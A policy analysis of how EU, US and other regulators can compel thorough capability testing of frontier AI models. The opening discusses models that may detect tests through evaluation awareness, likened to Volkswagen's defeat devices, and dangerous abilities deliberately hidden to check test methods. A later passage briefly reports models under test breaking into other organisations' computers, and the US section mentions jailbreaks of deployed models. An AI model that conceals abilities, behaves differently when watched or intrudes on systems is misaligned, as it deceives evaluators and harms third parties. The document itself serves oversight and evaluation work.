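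AI testers could also use a positive control by including a model with a dangerous ability that somebody had deliberately hidden, and checking whether their methods brought it out. If they missed it, a low score for the model under test would deserve little trust. Finding it would be only modestly reassuring, because the next model's abilities might be hidden differently.

Tests that the product cannot recognise are harder to arrange for language models than for aircraft or cars. An aircraft cannot detect a test, so the FAA only has to keep secrets from the people on board. Volkswagen's cars could detect laboratory tests only because engineers wrote software to do it. A language model reads the test itself and may develop evaluation awareness without anyone intending it.

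Testing cars outside the laboratory helped because regulators wanted to know about normal driving. A maximum-performance trial of an AI model involves unusual use, such as a thousand attempts at the same break-in, which may signal to the model that it is being tested. But a real attacker might also make a thousand attempts, so testers can copy the attacker's setup instead of trying to look like an ordinary customer.

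Outsiders caught Volkswagen because they could get the same cars the public drove and attach instruments to the exhaust. Anyone can similarly rent access to a public AI model, but the developer keeps the helpful-only version. Outsiders could check that version only with the developer's permission or a legal power to demand access.

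## Can EU regulators compel such a demonstration?

EU regulators can make a developer test its model seriously, hand over the results and open the model to outside testers, but they can't make it prove that its reported score is the highest anyone could get. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has held enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026 and exercises them through its AI Office.

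The AI Act's duty to test models produces evidence, but the developer runs the trial and may not try hard. The duty to hand over results can expose a weak trial if the developer recorded what it did. Only the power to test a model directly lets the regulator look for an ability that the developer never looked for. The Act covers companies that offer models on the EU market, wherever they are based, so a developer could avoid all three by keeping a model out of the EU. It is less clear how far they cover a model that a company uses only internally.

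### The duty to test

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of frontier models to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. Developers must also carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. The article sets no budget, number of attempts or minimum standard of elicitation.

The Code of Practice's Safety and Security chapter matters only to the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's page for the Code. Its drafters assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow these rules, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

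Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires elicitation that is at least state of the art, which the glossary defines as the forefront of research and technology, going beyond best practice. A developer that only did what its competitors do would therefore fall short. At a minimum, testers must match the elicitation skills of the misusers relevant to the risk. They must also match the model's expected use, so if customers will give a model a scaffold and a web browser, the testers should too.

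This comes close to naming an actor and a budget, which any claim about maximum performance needs. But the developer has a lot of influence over which actor it has to match, because the Code makes each signatory write its own risk scenarios. Matching a lone amateur takes much less money and time than matching a criminal gang. The Code precisely describes a ten-person hacking group, but uses it only to set how well a developer must protect its models from attack. The AI Office could reasonably use the same group to judge elicitation in cyber tests, but the Code doesn't oblige developers to use it that way.

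Appendix 3.4 of the Code covers the time, computing power and staff that testers need. For most risks and methods, its example of enough time is at least 20 working days, or four weeks. That is reasonable for an experiment, but the attackers the Code describes have several months.

The Code also accounts for what the tests miss in two ways. Developers must include open-ended testing that looks for unexpected behaviour and the boundaries of a model's capabilities, so a fixed list of questions is not enough. When deciding whether a risk is acceptable, they must also leave a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and for improvements after the assessment. The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk", but the Code gives no figure for it.

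A company that declines to sign the Code, as Meta did in July 2025, must still comply with Article 55. According to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a company that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the European Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". It could argue, for example, that its own testing protocol is as good as Appendix 3. The Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. However, following the Code is not conclusive evidence that a company has complied with the Act.

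### Models that resemble an earlier one

According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Code also requires signatories to have independent evaluators test a model unless they cannot find a qualified evaluator or the model is "similarly safe" to another that has already complied.

After release, signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version. Signatories can't normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 working days. This would give outsiders much of what they lack, but models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer" are exempt from this duty too.

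To claim the exemption for a particular risk, a developer compares its new model with a "safe reference model". The new model must not raise any materially different risk scenario, and it must score no more than negligibly higher on relevant light-weight benchmarks. The developer must also be unaware of any difference in design, tools or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

The exemption is sensible for a slightly cheaper version of a model that testers have already examined thoroughly. It is riskier when the benchmarks record only a few attempts. Two models with the same score on single attempts can have very different scores after fifty, so the new model could be more dangerous than the comparison suggests. The Code reduces this danger by requiring state-of-the-art benchmarks and a wide safety margin for measurement error, but doesn't eliminate it.

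The reference model may never have gone through a full assessment. A model on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025 can serve as the reference if the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Those models are now well behind the frontier, so this route mostly helps developers of weaker models.

### The duty to hand over results

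Before releasing a model, signatories must send the AI Office a Model Report. It must include every evaluation result relevant to the systemic risks, how the developer elicited the model's performance, and what access and resources its testers had. It must also compare the risks with safeguards in place to the risks when the model is "fully elicited". That phrase refers back to Appendix 3.2, so it means elicited to the standard described there, not necessarily to the model's maximum performance.

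The report must contain at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Samples could reveal information that is missing from a score. For instance, if the model refused the task in three of five samples, a score of 10% would be weak evidence of what it can do.

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require, and any other information it needs to judge whether a developer has complied. It can do this even if the developer has not signed the Code. The Commission must state the request's legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

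The Commission's requests for information make vague claims riskier for developers. If a developer says it "found no evidence" of a dangerous ability, the Commission can ask how many attempts it made, which tools it used and how much it spent. A developer that did little testing then has to say so or risk a fine.

Article 91 probably would not let the Commission demand a new trial. It covers documentation and information, which more naturally means things the developer already has or can compile. The Commission has a separate power for finding out what a better trial would reveal.

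### The power to test the model

Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk at EU level. The article mentions an alert from the Act's scientific panel as a particular reason to investigate, but does not require one. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but it does not need approval from the Board or the developer.

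Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, which took effect on 10 August 2026, sets out detailed and unusually strong rules for access. Article 2 lists access to the model's parameters, its source code and the computers that run it, as well as the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it is running. The Commission can request every level of access that the developer gives its own employees, as long as it is appropriate to the evaluation.

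Access to the parameters would allow fine-tuning, although the regulation doesn't mention fine-tuning. If the developer's employees can use a helpful-only version, the Commission could demand access to that too. Developers must ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. A low request limit would probably breach this rule if the trial involved a thousand attempts at each task. The Commission can also set minimum requirements for speed and volume, which determine how much test-time compute a trial can use in practice. But Article 2 doesn't specify who pays for that compute.

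The Commission can require the developer to switch off logging that would record the testers' activity. This helps keep the tasks secret and prevents the developer from watching the trial and preparing its answers during it.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the evaluation. When it does, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. This is awkward because some of the people best at elicitation work for companies that developers hire to test their models. The regulation doesn't ban them, but the developer under evaluation can object if it thinks an expert lacks the required independence or expertise. The Commission can also choose experts from the scientific panel, which has 60 members according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

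If an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission request safeguards. It can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is necessary and appropriate. If a developer offers safeguards during talks with the AI Office, the Commission can make the offer binding.

Article 93 does not expressly let the Commission order a developer to repeat a maximum-performance trial with better methods. It lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU, but it does not mention Article 55, which contains the duty to test. The Commission can still fine a developer for poor testing or run its own evaluation, and the threat of a fine or a restriction might persuade the developer to offer a repeat trial.

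In urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, Article 5 of the regulation allows the Commission to take interim measures before it opens proceedings for a fine. These measures include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs prima facie evidence that the developer has broken the Act, so an alarming test result would not be enough if the developer had met all its duties.

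Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can be fined for refusing access for an evaluation, even if no other violation is proven.

### What the Commission has done with these powers

Within a month, the Commission had used its power to request information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026) dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq, a publisher of law firms' articles, dates them to 29 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right. Borak (2026) reported on 26 August that a Commission spokesman had confirmed the requests, and Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, which Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents,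 l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) dates to the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

More than 30 companies received requests. In October, Virkkunen said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety, and about 20 had received questions about copyright and training data (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. The requests came after models under test had broken into other organisations' computers that summer.

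Mätzler notes that the documents were titled "Simple request for information". Under another part of the Act, which covers AI systems rather than models, companies do not have to answer a simple request. Article 91 has no such exception, and Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply, so developers of general-purpose models should assume they have to reply.

The safety questions cover theft of models, monitoring after release, the access that outside evaluators get and what developers do with the evaluators' recommendations, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). They are relevant to how well developers test, but they do not require a developer to run a particular trial. Virkkunen added that the Commission had sent companies guidance on how outside evaluations should work, because advanced models were becoming harder to assess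 and evaluators needed expertise and enough time.

There was no public sign of an Article 92 evaluation by early December 2026. The Commission could have begun one quietly, since Article 92 doesn't require an announcement, but its stated approach makes a slower start more likely. According to *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission prefers to hold technical talks with developers first and use its formal powers only when talks are not enough.

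Before the Commission's powers took effect, Anthropic voluntarily offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model, according to Agence Europe. ENISA's access to GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5, reported in September, was probably voluntary too, because Article 92 empowers the Commission, not ENISA, to demand access. Voluntary access can still allow good tests, but the developer decides what to offer and may leave out the parameters or a helpful-only version.

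etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is preparing to do more testing itself and is building secure environments in which to examine the most advanced models. Staffing may be a tighter limit than the law. Agence Europe counted 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff as working on AI safety, and they have other duties besides running trials. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, that recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Outside experts could fill some of the gap, but the Commission has had to work out what qualifications they should have under the Code.

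### From a claimed limit to a fine

Suppose a developer with €20 billion in annual turnover signs the Code and releases a model in the EU. The developer states in its Model Report that the model cannot reliably break into well-protected company networks. The model succeeded on 4% of test networks, and the developer treats a 30% success rate as dangerous.

The AI Office is sceptical because another company's similar model did much better. It raises this with the developer, gets a vague reply and sends a formal request under Article 91. It asks for the number of attempts, the scaffold, the computing budget, the hours of expert work and the results from the helpful-only version. The developer answers truthfully that it made one attempt per network with a basic scaffold, spent €15,000 in total and did not test a helpful-only version.

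The AI Office can now see that the trial was weak, but it still doesn't know what the model can do. It consults the AI Board and opens an evaluation. The Commission demands the model's parameters, the helpful-only version and enough computing capacity for 100 attempts per network. It also has the developer switch off logging. Independent experts spend six weeks and €600,000 and get the model to break into 45% of the networks.

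If a system scored 45%, the danger to the public would probably justify a Commission request under Article 93 for safeguards, such as blocking certain cyber requests, or for a restriction on sales until the safeguards work. The Commission could request safeguards even if the developer had tested properly, because that part of Article 93 depends on risk and not fault.

The Commission can also fine the developer, but only if it finds that the developer broke the Act intentionally or negligently. It first sends the developer its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes. The developer would struggle to defend itself, because one attempt with a basic scaffold is not state-of-the-art elicitation, and its own scenario described a criminal group that would make many attempts. The maximum fine is 3% of €20 billion, or €600 million, but the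 Commission must keep the fine proportionate and take into account the developer's commitments under the Code. The developer can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The developer might instead have spent €500,000, used the best published methods, tested a helpful-only version and still got only 4%, while the experts reached 45% with a scaffold invented after the model's release. The claimed limit would still be wrong, and the Commission could still request safeguards. But it would struggle to show negligence, because the developer had done what the law required at the time. That would not settle whether the developer had to test again.

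A credible threat of fines would change the developer's incentives. In the earlier invented example, an extra week of elicitation cost a developer about €4.7 million more on average than it saved. If skipping that week raised the chance of a €600 million fine by more than about 0.8 percentage points, doing the extra work would save money on average. With a €60 million fine, the increase would have to exceed about 8 percentage points. The Commission can create a risk of that size without evaluating every model, but it probably needs to evaluate some.

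### Effort, not outcome

The EU's testing duty is what lawyers in continental Europe call an obligation of means, as opposed to an obligation of result. A doctor has an obligation of means, because he owes a patient proper care but not a cure, while a carrier that promises to deliver a parcel has an obligation of result. A developer must search competently for its model's maximum performance, with at least the resources of the relevant attackers, but does not break the law merely because somebody later gets a higher score.

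That is a reasonable choice, since a duty to find the true maximum would be impossible to satisfy. Even the Commission's own evaluation, with full access to the parameters, would give only a lower bound. But the developer still has too much say over what counts as enough effort. The FAA approves the plan for an evacuation test beforehand, while neither the AI Act nor the Code requires the AI Office to approve a developer's trial in advance. The AI Office usually learns about the methods from the Model Report, when the tests are over and the release may be days away. The guidance it sent with its August requests is a step towards setting the conditions itself, although so far it concerns outside evaluations and not the developers' own trials.

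## Can US regulators compel it, and what do other countries do?

No US federal regulator has the European Commission's general power to demand a frontier model and test it. Federal testers get models because developers agree to provide them. State laws require large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. In practice, developers are less free to refuse the federal government than these arrangements suggest. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and two weeks later OpenAI limited a release at the government's request.

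### Testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the main federal contact for AI developers and has testing agreements with five of them. Anthropic and OpenAI made theirs in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026.

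By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements support testing in classified settings, where officials can use what they know about real attacks. Developers "frequently" provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards, but the announcement mentions no duty to do so every time, and no minimum for computing power, time or access to the parameters. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements did not make the testing public or cover every frontier developer.

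President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created another route, for hacking skills only. Under the order, agencies must develop a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

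A rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The American ceiling of 30 days is about 21 working days, close to the 20 that the EU's Code gives as an example of a minimum.

Weak elicitation could cause problems even before the 30 days begin. If the NSA's benchmark allows only one attempt at each task, a model that usually needs ten to succeed may fall below the threshold, and the government would then have no reason to ask to examine it more closely.

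Outsiders can't check whether this happens. A White House official said the government had finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). But the White House did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or when companies would start using the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

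Keeping the tasks secret makes sense, because developers could train on them and attackers could learn from them. There seems to be much less reason to keep the number of attempts, the types of tool or the budget secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside experts to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers' money, assess the standards while government agencies keep the final decision.

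*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, is more hopeful. It argues that the order rejects a mandatory regime but creates the benchmark such a regime would need. That is true for hacking if the benchmark is good, but the order creates nothing similar for biological weapons.

### The export-control order

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals, inside or outside the US, access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic responded by cutting off all users.

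Commerce did this through a confidential "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence to export something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. This letter was unprecedented in its breadth, since it covered every foreign national, including those living in the US without permanent residence.

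According to Anthropic, the government was worried about reported ways of "jailbreaking" the models, or getting round their safeguards. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticises the decision as arbitrary because it relied on no formal testing process or agreed threshold. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

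The letter's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cited. One concerns military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter covered all foreign nationals and identified no military-intelligence use. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

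Answering a foreigner's prompt may not count as exporting the model. Under the export rules, releasing technology or source code to a foreign national inside the US counts as exporting it to that person's country. But a Fable user receives only an answer, not the parameters or the code. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it has said that potential access alone is not a release.

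Commerce could reply that users can copy some of a model's abilities by "distillation", which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay's answer is that people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules don't treat giving a foreigner the program as a release. This comparison helps Anthropic but isn't decisive. Reconstructing source code is slow and difficult, whereas Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories have already extracted abilities from its models by distillation. A software company sued over the letter on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

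### Is that compulsion?

On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The government approved a broad launch in early July.

The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the Anthropic episode was an implicit threat to every other developer, which makes the framework voluntary in name only. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion. An earlier article in Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop a permit system without a plausible basis in statute. They might, but a developer losing sales every day can't comfortably wait for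 a ruling, and suing the government could damage a relationship the developer needs.

So the leverage amounts to compulsion over a model's release, but it is a much weaker way to compel a good trial. A frightened developer will probably lend the government its model, and knowingly lying to federal officials is already a crime. But no rule specifies how hard the developer must search for the model's maximum performance, and Commerce has published no standard for judging whether a search is adequate.

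The episode may strengthen developers' incentive not to look for weaknesses, because Anthropic lost access to its market after someone reported one in its safeguards. A published threshold, with a known procedure for fixing the problem, would reduce this incentive but not eliminate it.

### What state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework describing how they identify dangerous capabilities, what thresholds they use and how they involve outside assessors. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The law does not specify a number of attempts, a budget or a type of scaffold for testing, and it does not require developers to fine-tune the model or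 test a helpful-only version.

A developer's own promises can fill part of this gap. SB 53 requires companies to follow their published frameworks, so California's attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a violation if a company promised full elicitation and then tested with little effort. Seven of the twelve companies in METR's comparison had made such a promise. But the same rule favours vague frameworks, because it is much harder to prove that a company broke a promise of only "appropriate testing".

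New York's RAISE Act came closer to a standard of effort before the governor negotiated changes. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required a detailed testing procedure to assess whether a model could become more dangerous if somebody modified it, ran it with more computing power or combined it with other software. These are the right questions about attainable performance, although the bill still set no budget for answering them. It also required developers to keep enough detail for a third party to repeat their tests. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is much closer to California's.

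Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits starting in 2028, which IAPP's *A View From DC* identifies as its main distinguishing feature. An auditor who checks a company against its own plan can find where the company failed to follow it, but can't do much if the plan requires too little. None of the three laws appears to set a minimum standard of elicitation.

### Who would test under the federal proposals?

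Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would have the Department of Energy run the tests and let the department demand a system's code, training data and parameters. The department's testers would need expertise comparable to that of sophisticated malicious actors, which comes closer than the other proposals to specifying an adversary. The EU Code has a similar requirement to match the elicitation skills of likely misusers, but under the Act the government would have to meet it.

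OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint also calls for government testing, and would require developers to submit their models to CAISI before release. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) analyses the plan clause by clause and finds that its most important duties depend on methods nobody has yet agreed on. CAISI would develop these methods with the companies whose models it tests. There is a practical reason for this, since the companies have the models and much of the expertise, but it would give them influence over how hard the tests are.

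Anthropic (2026) proposes that developers run their own tests and then give at least one independent evaluator access to their most capable models. The evaluator would publish a review and could disagree with the developer's conclusions. To stop companies from "evaluator shopping" for the most lenient reviewer, the government could rate evaluators and randomly assign the top-rated ones. The plan doesn't specify how much time or access evaluators should get, but a regulator could treat it as a violation if they had too little of either for a high-integrity evaluation. Few other proposed rules would directly penalise a weak trial.

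Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would give the job to private verifiers. Their June discussion draft would have let CAISI license these verifiers and authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office. In July they introduced the safety provisions in the U.S. House as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Under this bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers instead. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a verifier, which would report at least every six months.

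The verifier would assess whether the developer's framework, governance and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough for a model's benefits to outweigh it. This assessment is much broader than a test of the model's maximum performance, and a verifier could complete it mostly by reading documents. The bill guarantees access to records, staff and "systems", but it does not mention parameters or helpful-only versions.

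The bill could still lead to demanding trials. The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for assessments, and these could include elicitation. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. This is close to a power to order a repeat trial, which the Commission does not expressly have.

Verifiers would also have a reason to look hard, because they could lose their licence if a model they had verified turned out to have inadequate protections. But the developer would choose and pay the verifier, and the bill makes verifiers immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Conflict-of-interest rules would help, but a verifier known for discoveries that cost developers money might struggle to find clients.

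### What would follow from a bad result?

In the earlier hypothetical, a developer's cheap trial found that its model broke into 4% of company networks, while outside experts got it into 45%. Under SB 53, California could fine the developer if it broke a promise in its framework by relying on the cheap trial, or if it misled the public about the risk, but the law would not block the model.

Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI might discover the 45% figure, but it could not stop the release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the system without a result. Khan concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. The blueprint's main sanction is liability for severe harm, which would apply only after the harm had occurred, and the blueprint describes it only as a principle.

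The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would fine a company at least $1 million a day for releasing a model without cooperating with the programme. A company that cooperated and got a terrible score could still release its model, because the bill only requires participation.

Anthropic's plan goes further, though it presents the enforcement powers as options. If the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards, a regulator could fine the developer, forbid further releases until the problem is fixed or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could let the regulator act only on listed violations and require it to go to court first.

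The FRONTIER Act would also let the government block a model, but only for an "imminent catastrophic risk". The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding and for a renewable 90 days on a full finding. A 45% score might not meet that standard if the developer kept the model behind good safeguards. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill but wants the government to have tools for closing safety gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

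In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and a government power to block risky training. Blocking training would take effect earlier than banning release, which matters if a model could do harm inside the company that made it.

Critics disagree about whether these plans are too strong or too weak. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that a regulatory choke point will become a political tool for whoever holds office next. It also argues that CAISI can already test models without a new law. The government's treatment of Anthropic in June makes the warning hard to dismiss, but it weakens the argument about CAISI, because the government blocked a model without the tests or procedures that a law could have required.

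In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law, where they would soon be out of date. However, a standard for how much effort testers must make need not go out of date quickly. Congress could require testers to match the effort of a realistic attacker and let the regulator update the details.

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reports. Khan warns that under a similar proposal in OpenAI's blueprint, Congress could override working state laws years before the federal replacement functions. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* also criticizes the bill for doing little to set up the body that would run it.

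The bill's prospects are uncertain. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined AI package might be ready for a floor vote in December. Democrats won both chambers in the midterms, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

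### Legal limits on a US testing duty

A president can try to require testing without Congress, but the requirement may not last. In October 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about industries important to national defence, to demand reports from developers training models with more than 10^26 operations, including the results of safety tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for regular reports in September 2024 but never finished it, and President Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office.

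Supporters of Biden's approach could cite the Act's broad powers to gather information about industry. Opponents thought the approach stretched an emergency manufacturing law into a general system of AI oversight. Mandatory trials would be even harder to justify under the Act. The Supreme Court now expects clear authority from Congress when an agency claims power over a question of great economic importance, and in 2024 judges stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. A regulator that wants to demand trials would therefore be much safer with a new statute.

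Congress would have to respect the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court applied a lenient test to rules requiring businesses to disclose factual and uncontroversial information about their services. A score on a fixed task, published with its settings, looks like that kind of information. Developers could cite *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), in which a federal appeals court blocked a California law's requirement that online companies report on how their services might expose children to harmful content. The court objected to making companies give opinions about such harms, even in reports meant only for the state.

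A duty to report "12 successes in 100 attempts, with these tools and this budget" should therefore be easier to defend than a duty to declare that a model is dangerous. Running the tests is mostly conduct rather than speech.

Blocking a model raises a different free-speech problem. Federal appeals judges treated source code as protected speech in disputes about encryption around 2000, and a developer could argue that its model or the model's answers deserve the same protection. The government could reply that it is regulating what a machine does, and that people don't read a model's parameters for ideas. If the courts sided with developers, a licensing law would probably need clear criteria, quick decisions and judicial review, with the burden of proof on the government. The emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act already include expiry dates, an expedited hearing at which the Secretary must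 justify the order, and judicial review.

The Fourth Amendment restricts searches of businesses as well as homes. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let police inspect hotels' guest registers on demand. Except in special cases, a business must have a chance to get a neutral review before it faces a penalty for refusing. The Court recognised only four industries so closely regulated that surprise inspections might be acceptable: alcohol, firearms, mining and car scrapyards. For now, AI developers have the better argument that they fall outside this exception, because their industry has no comparable history of regulation, though supporters of inspections could argue that frontier AI is at least as dangerous as car scrapyards.

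Giving the developer notice and letting a judge hear objections first is less of a problem for a structured trial than for a raid, because a trial takes weeks and needs the developer's help to set up. The main risk is that the developer could use the delay to prepare an easier version of the model, so the order should also require it to preserve the current one.

Trade secrets can count as property, and the government must pay for property it takes. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker objected to the EPA's use and disclosure of its safety data. The Supreme Court held that this was not a taking if Monsanto had submitted the data knowing the agency might disclose it. It could be a taking for data from earlier years, when the law had promised confidentiality. Congress could therefore make disclosure to a regulator a condition of selling a model, if it states the terms beforehand.

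Developers could cite a 2002 appeals ruling against a Massachusetts law that could have made cigarette companies' ingredient lists public. But testing a model in confidence reduces a secret's value far less than publishing the secret does. The FRONTIER Act also exempts verifiers' reports from freedom-of-information requests and permits redactions in the public versions.

### The UK, South Korea and China

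The UK relies on agreements with developers, as US federal testers mostly do. AISI tests models before and after release. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the government's founding paper, states that the institute is not a regulator. It can publish good methods and embarrass a developer that refuses access, but it cannot itself fine that developer or seize a model.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires risk assessment for systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, a threshold set by government decree. Under Article 32, developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and send the results to the science ministry. The Act sets no explicit standard for how thoroughly developers must elicit a system's capabilities. If the ministry suspects a violation, it can demand documents, inspect a company's premises and order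 corrections. But the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is less than a frontier developer could spend on a few hours of testing, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year.

China has the strongest compulsory testing of the three, but it mostly tests something other than maximum performance. Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023), providers of services offered to the public that could influence opinion must pass a security assessment. Article 19 also requires them to cooperate with inspections, explain their training data and algorithms, and provide technical support.

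Under a February 2024 technical standard for the assessment, testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. They also draw at least 300 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. Many of the listed risks concern political content, discrimination and other unlawful material. These tests measure how a model behaves with its safeguards on, so a model that is excellent at hacking could still pass by refusing to do it.

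## How is a system pushed to its limit, and how much does that change the result?

Testers push a system to its limit by finding out why it fails, changing the setup and trying again until further changes stop helping. In some real tests, this has produced gains as large as the one in the earlier hypothetical example, where the result rose from 4% to 45% of test networks. On other tasks, extra effort barely changes the result, and testers often can't tell whether it will help until they try.

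### An early estimate of the gains

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed ways of improving a model after its main training. These included letting it use a web browser, asking it to reason step by step, and having it write many answers and choose the best. Researchers had measured each method on different tasks, which made the results hard to compare. Davidson and colleagues therefore asked how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. If a developer trained the model with C operations, and would have needed C′ operations to match the improved model through training alone, then:

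compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

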